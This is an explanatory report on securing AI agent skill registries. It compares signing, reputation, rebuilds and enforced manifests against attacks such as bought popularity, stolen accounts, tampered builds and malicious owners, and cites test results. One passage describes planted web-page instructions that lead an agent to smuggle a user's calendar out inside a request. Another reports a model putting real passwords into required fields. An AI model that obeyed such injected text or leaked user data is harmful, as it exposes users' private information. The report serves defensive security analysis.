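In February, OpenClaw announced that it would scan every skill on ClawHub with VirusTotal. It also appointed O'Reilly, who had faked the download count the month before, as its lead security adviser. skills.sh added audits by three security companies, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. The npm dates come from Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026), which summarises a report by the security firm Intel 471.

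| Registry | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | VirusTotal scans from February; a fix for the false-download flaw in March; Skill Cards and SkillSpector from June; later, one counted install per logged-in user and no deduction for uninstalls |
| skills.sh | Audits by Gen, Socket and Snyk; skills flagged as malicious disappear from search and the leaderboard; audit results appear before installation |
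| npm | A setting in April that makes users' software wait before installing new releases; a plan, announced in June, to stop running installation scripts unless the user allows them |
| PyPI | No new files for releases more than 14 days old |

Intel 471 expects npm's changes to make simple attacks less reliable, but it found attackers already using malware that runs when someone opens a folder or uses the package normally. In June, other attackers abused npm's trusted publishing to release packages without a stolen password or long-lived token. Most of the changes in the table concern malicious files and how publishers release packages. Only ClawHub changed how it counts popularity. skills.sh hides a skill once a scanner identifies it as malicious, but as of March it still ranked the rest by usage, which gives attackers the same reason to inflate the numbers.

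## Which attacks does each safeguard stop?

Reputation, signing, rebuilding and permission limits each work against some attacks and not others. The table below compares them across six attacks, assuming each safeguard works as well as it currently can. Code signing here means that the installer accepts a release only if the expected publisher's usual release process signed it. An enforced manifest means that the host system blocks any action not listed in the tool's manifest, whether a script or the agent attempts it.

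"Stops" means the attack fails before the tool runs. "Limits" means the attack happens less often or does less harm. "Reveals" means the attack leaves evidence that somebody could use to block it, if they look in time.

| Attack | Reputation | Code signing | Reproducible build | Enforced manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought popularity | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits |
| Lookalike publisher | Reveals | Stops | No effect | Limits |
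| Stolen publishing account | No effect | Stops | Reveals | Limits |
| Tampered build | No effect | No effect | Reveals | Limits |
| Owner turns malicious | Limits | No effect | No effect | Limits |
| Outside content changed after review | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits |

A lookalike skill starts with a short record, which is visible on its listing until the impostor buys a longer one. Reputation also discourages an owner from turning malicious, but only weakly if the skill is free and the owner earns nothing from its name.

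Signing stops an attacker who has stolen only a registry password or token. It fails if the attacker tampers with the build or controls the release process, because the malicious files then get a genuine signature.

A rebuild misses any attacker, whether owner or thief, who can put the malicious code in the source.

The manifest limits every attack because it applies to any code, whoever wrote it, but a very broad list limits little.

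### A calendar skill under attack

Suppose a publisher called Alder offers a skill named `week-ahead` that reads the user's calendar every Monday, looks up public holidays on Alder's website and emails the user a plan. The skill has 40,000 downloads, and Alder signs every release. Its manifest allows it only to read the calendar, fetch pages from Alder's website and send email to the user's own address. The user's account can also reach saved passwords, login keys and a mailbox, and each attacker wants all of it.

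The table shows what the user loses as each safeguard joins the ones to its left. "Everything" means the passwords, keys, mail and calendar.

| Attack | Reputation alone | Signing added | Rebuild added | Enforced manifest added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought popularity | Everything | Everything | Everything | Calendar |
| Lookalike publisher | Everything | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Stolen publishing account | Everything | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
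| Tampered build | Everything | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Owner turns malicious | Everything | Everything | Everything | Calendar |
| Outside content changed | Everything | Everything | Everything | Calendar |

In the **bought popularity** attack, Alder is a thief who paid for the 40,000 downloads. The signature is genuine and the package matches its source, so neither check finds a problem. The manifest stops the skill from accessing the passwords and keys. But Alder runs the permitted website, so the skill can send Alder the user's appointments by hiding them in its request for the list of holidays.

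**Lookalike publisher.** A stranger posts a copy under the name `A1der`. A user who overlooks the publisher's short record loses everything, but an installer set to require Alder's signature refuses the copy. If the installer isn't set to require a particular signer, `A1der` can sign its own copy and list its own website in the manifest, and the user loses the calendar.

A thief with Alder's registry password can upload a new version that inherits the download count, but the installer refuses it because it lacks the usual signature. If the thief also controls the release process and the source, the new version passes both the signature check and the rebuild. The manifest still protects the passwords and keys. The malicious code can read the calendar but can't send it anywhere useful to the thief, because Alder owns the permitted website and email goes only to the user. It could still put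 a link to a fake login page in Monday's email.

**Tampered build.** An attacker slips malicious code into the build, and Alder's release process signs the result. An independent rebuild produces a different file. If the installer waits until the two files have been compared, the user loses nothing. Otherwise, the manifest limits what the attacker can do, just as it limits the thief with the stolen account.

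**Owner turns malicious.** After two honest years, Alder adds a line of code that copies appointments to its website. The signature is valid, the rebuild matches and the manifest has always allowed the connection, so none of these checks stops the attack. To get the passwords, Alder would have to request a new permission, and the user would have to grant it.

**Outside content changed.** Alder lets its web domain expire. A stranger buys it and replaces the holiday page with instructions telling the agent to include next month's appointments in its next request. Signatures and rebuilds can't detect this because no file in the skill has changed. Without the manifest, the stranger could request the passwords too.

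Even with all four safeguards, three of the six attacks still steal the user's calendar, because the skill needs the calendar to work. Protecting it would require checking what each outgoing message contains. In *RuntimeTickets*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) tested malicious skills that tried to send data out. A fixed list of permitted recipients let 75% of the attempted attacks through, including some that sent stolen data to the same recipient as the user's real task. Pan and colleagues' manifest system, SkillGuard, also let such attacks through, because it checked whether a skill could send data but not where the data went.

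Gao and colleagues then had a language model write rules for each task before the skill ran, covering who may receive data, what it may contain and how much the skill may send. Ordinary software enforced the rules, so the skill's text couldn't override them. The system stopped every attack and blocked no harmless runs. For `week-ahead`, such a rule could allow the holiday request to contain a country and a year but no appointments. In the experiment, though, the researchers specified each task's correct delivery in advance, and somebody would have to do the same for a request as loose as "plan my week".

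### What each safeguard needs from the others

A signature links a release to a publisher, but the user still needs a reason to trust that publisher, and often the only one available is reputation. Reputation also needs signing, because otherwise an attacker can publish under a trusted publisher's name. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) credits signing with covering all five kinds of malicious-skill attack in its study. That is true only if somebody vets publishers before accepting their signatures.

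A good record with one tool may also be weak evidence about the next. In the simulations of *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), dishonest agents used a good record on one kind of task to win trust on another. Only one of four defences removed this advantage, by giving an agent no credit for other work until it had attempted the new task, but a single failed attempt was enough to get around that rule. Similarly, Alder's record with `week-ahead` would be poor evidence about a new banking skill.

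A rebuild needs a record of which source to build, and signed provenance can supply it. Someone also needs to review that source. One security expert surveyed for *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) said that building from source "only helps if someone scans and reviews the code".

A manifest works only if the host enforces it, and hosts differ even within one company. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code uses a skill's `allowed-tools` field when authorising actions, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read the field. The manifest also needs a signature or hash. Otherwise a thief could replace it with one that lists more permissions and keep the user's old approval.

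Approval of a skill may not cover everything the skill uses. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a signed skill that a user has authorised to pay one invoice. The skill relies on a second skill, which updates itself and changes the recipient. The first skill's signature and the permission to make a payment both remain valid.

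Zhu and Wang propose hashing the skill together with everything it depends on, checking the hash again just before the payment, and requiring new approval if anything has changed. They tested the logic on a small model implementation, not on working agents. They separately checked 549 public skills and found none with a header field for listing dependencies, so the host would have to identify them itself.

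Hashing can't cover the outside web pages that many skills rely on. Li and colleagues cite a scan by the security firm AIR in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, took instructions from at least one outside source that could change.

### Tests of safeguards in combination

No published experiment appears to have tested reputation, signing, rebuilding and enforced manifests together on agent tools. The evidence for ordinary software is also thin. Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 76 works in *SoK* and concluded that earlier research had mostly classified attacks and paid too little attention to which defences work. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) includes a table matching safeguards to attacks, but it draws on published literature, not experiments. The first table in this section isn't based on experiments either,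 but on how the safeguards work and on past incidents.

Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) ran the closest test for skills in *Agent Skill Security*. They submitted 35 malicious and 10 harmless skills to a mock registry with two kinds of check. Fixed rules covered signatures, trusted publishers, file hashes, version numbers and suspicious code. A language model looked for mismatches between a skill's description, permissions and instructions.

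| Check | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model | 42.9% | 20% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20% |

If the two checks had missed skills independently, together they would have admitted about 23% (0.529 × 0.429). They admitted fewer because the rules caught forged or altered releases and the model caught deceptive text. An attacker who properly signs a deceptive skill would only have to get past the model. These percentages are best read as rough, because the sample is tiny (20% is two skills) and two of the figures don't correspond to whole numbers out of 35.

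Badhe and colleagues also tested updates, which matter most after a theft or when a publisher turns malicious. They compared 200 new versions, half of them malicious, with the versions they replaced. Checks on the publisher, dependencies and permissions caught 80 of the malicious versions, and a measure of how much the instructions had changed caught the other 20. The strictest setting also flagged 37 of the 100 harmless updates. A looser one flagged 5 and still caught every malicious version. However, the 20 versions caught by the instruction measure had changed the instructions a great deal, while `postmark-mcp` turned malicious with one added line, which a measure of overall similarity could easily miss.

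Niu and colleagues ran 406 attacks on three versions of OpenClaw with five language models. None of the three platforms had skill signing. SeClaw, the most heavily protected, partially implemented eight of the eleven defences they considered. Attacks on it succeeded 34.9% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% on ordinary OpenClaw. For three kinds of attack hidden in a skill's instructions, the success rate was 28 percentage points lower on SeClaw, which restricts what skills may do and checks those restrictions before each operation.

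These differences don't isolate the effect of any one defence, because the researchers compared whole platforms and didn't switch individual defences on and off. For example, malicious plugins succeeded every time on the other two platforms and never on SeClaw, simply because SeClaw doesn't load plugins bundled with skills.

Adding protection can also make some attacks easier. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks hidden in documents succeeded 58% of the time on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw. Niu and colleagues attribute this to SeClaw's more structured functions, which have required fields that the model filled with real passwords it had previously left out. *SkillJack* (2026) includes a similar warning about agents that write their own skills, where filtering at an early stage changed which skills the agent used later. Four safeguards that work separately could therefore interfere with one another,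 and only a combined test would show it.

### Who does the work

| Safeguard | Who does the work | Which publishers can comply | What a false alarm costs | Can it run before loading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Users and the registry | All, though newcomers start with nothing | An honest newcomer loses users | Yes |
| Code signing | The publisher, and whoever lists the expected signers | Most, through a service such as Sigstore | The installer refuses a genuine release | Yes, almost instantly |
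| Reproducible build | The registry or an outside rebuilder | Most on npm, a minority on PyPI, none with remote servers | A genuine release waits while somebody investigates | Yes, if the rebuild has finished |
| Enforced manifest | The author or registry writes it, and the agent's maker enforces it | Anyone, but few existing lists are accurate | A task fails halfway, or the user gets another prompt | Only in part, since it has to act during the task |

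Ladisa and colleagues asked 17 experts to rate the usefulness and cost of safeguards for ordinary open-source software from 1 to 5. Code signing scored 3.7 for usefulness and 3.1 for cost. Version pinning was as useful as signing and cost much less (2.2). Reproducible builds scored 4.2 for usefulness and 4.1 for cost, and sandboxing, the nearest equivalent to an enforced manifest, scored 3.9 and 4.2. Manual review of source code cost the most (4.8), and a rebuild depends on it to catch a malicious author. The survey dates from 2022, before skills existed, and review may cost less now that language models can do some of the reading.

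The main obstacle for manifests is probably getting skill authors to fill them in correctly. Pan and colleagues found that their list of permission types covered 99.93% of the files, web pages and other protected objects in 1,260 real skills. But Pandey and colleagues found that few skill authors fill in even the existing field, and most who do get it wrong.

A safeguard's false alarms can do more damage than the attacks it prevents. When Badhe and colleagues added a crude keyword filter to skill search, it rejected 158 of 177 harmless skills, and the chance of finding the right skill in the top five results fell from about 63% to 6%. Each warning that doesn't block anything does less harm, but users may learn to ignore such warnings. Koc and colleagues found an advisory on a third of the ClawHub skills with a clean verdict.

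Asking for approval after every update has the same drawback. Li and colleagues suggest asking again only when a skill's contents change substantially, but that would let a one-line change through. Asking only when the manifest gains a permission would mean fewer requests and be harder to evade, though it wouldn't catch an owner like Alder, who needs no new permission.

Checking a signature or hash takes almost no time. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes certificates that contain a hash of all an agent's tools and take about 97 microseconds to check. Scanning takes longer, but *Scan Before You Install* (2026) concludes that automated checks of every published version look feasible.

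An agent's own software can also refuse a component before the agent uses it. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents such a check for coding agents, which often request outdated packages from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29% of runs. YUL blocks the request, tells the agent which version to use and checks again when the agent retries. With YUL installed, Opus ended with the newest version in 93% of the runs in which it first chose an outdated one.

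A rule to always take the newest version conflicts with pinning and with waiting a few days before updating. The rule could instead require the newest version that has the expected signature, matches an independent rebuild and has passed its waiting period.
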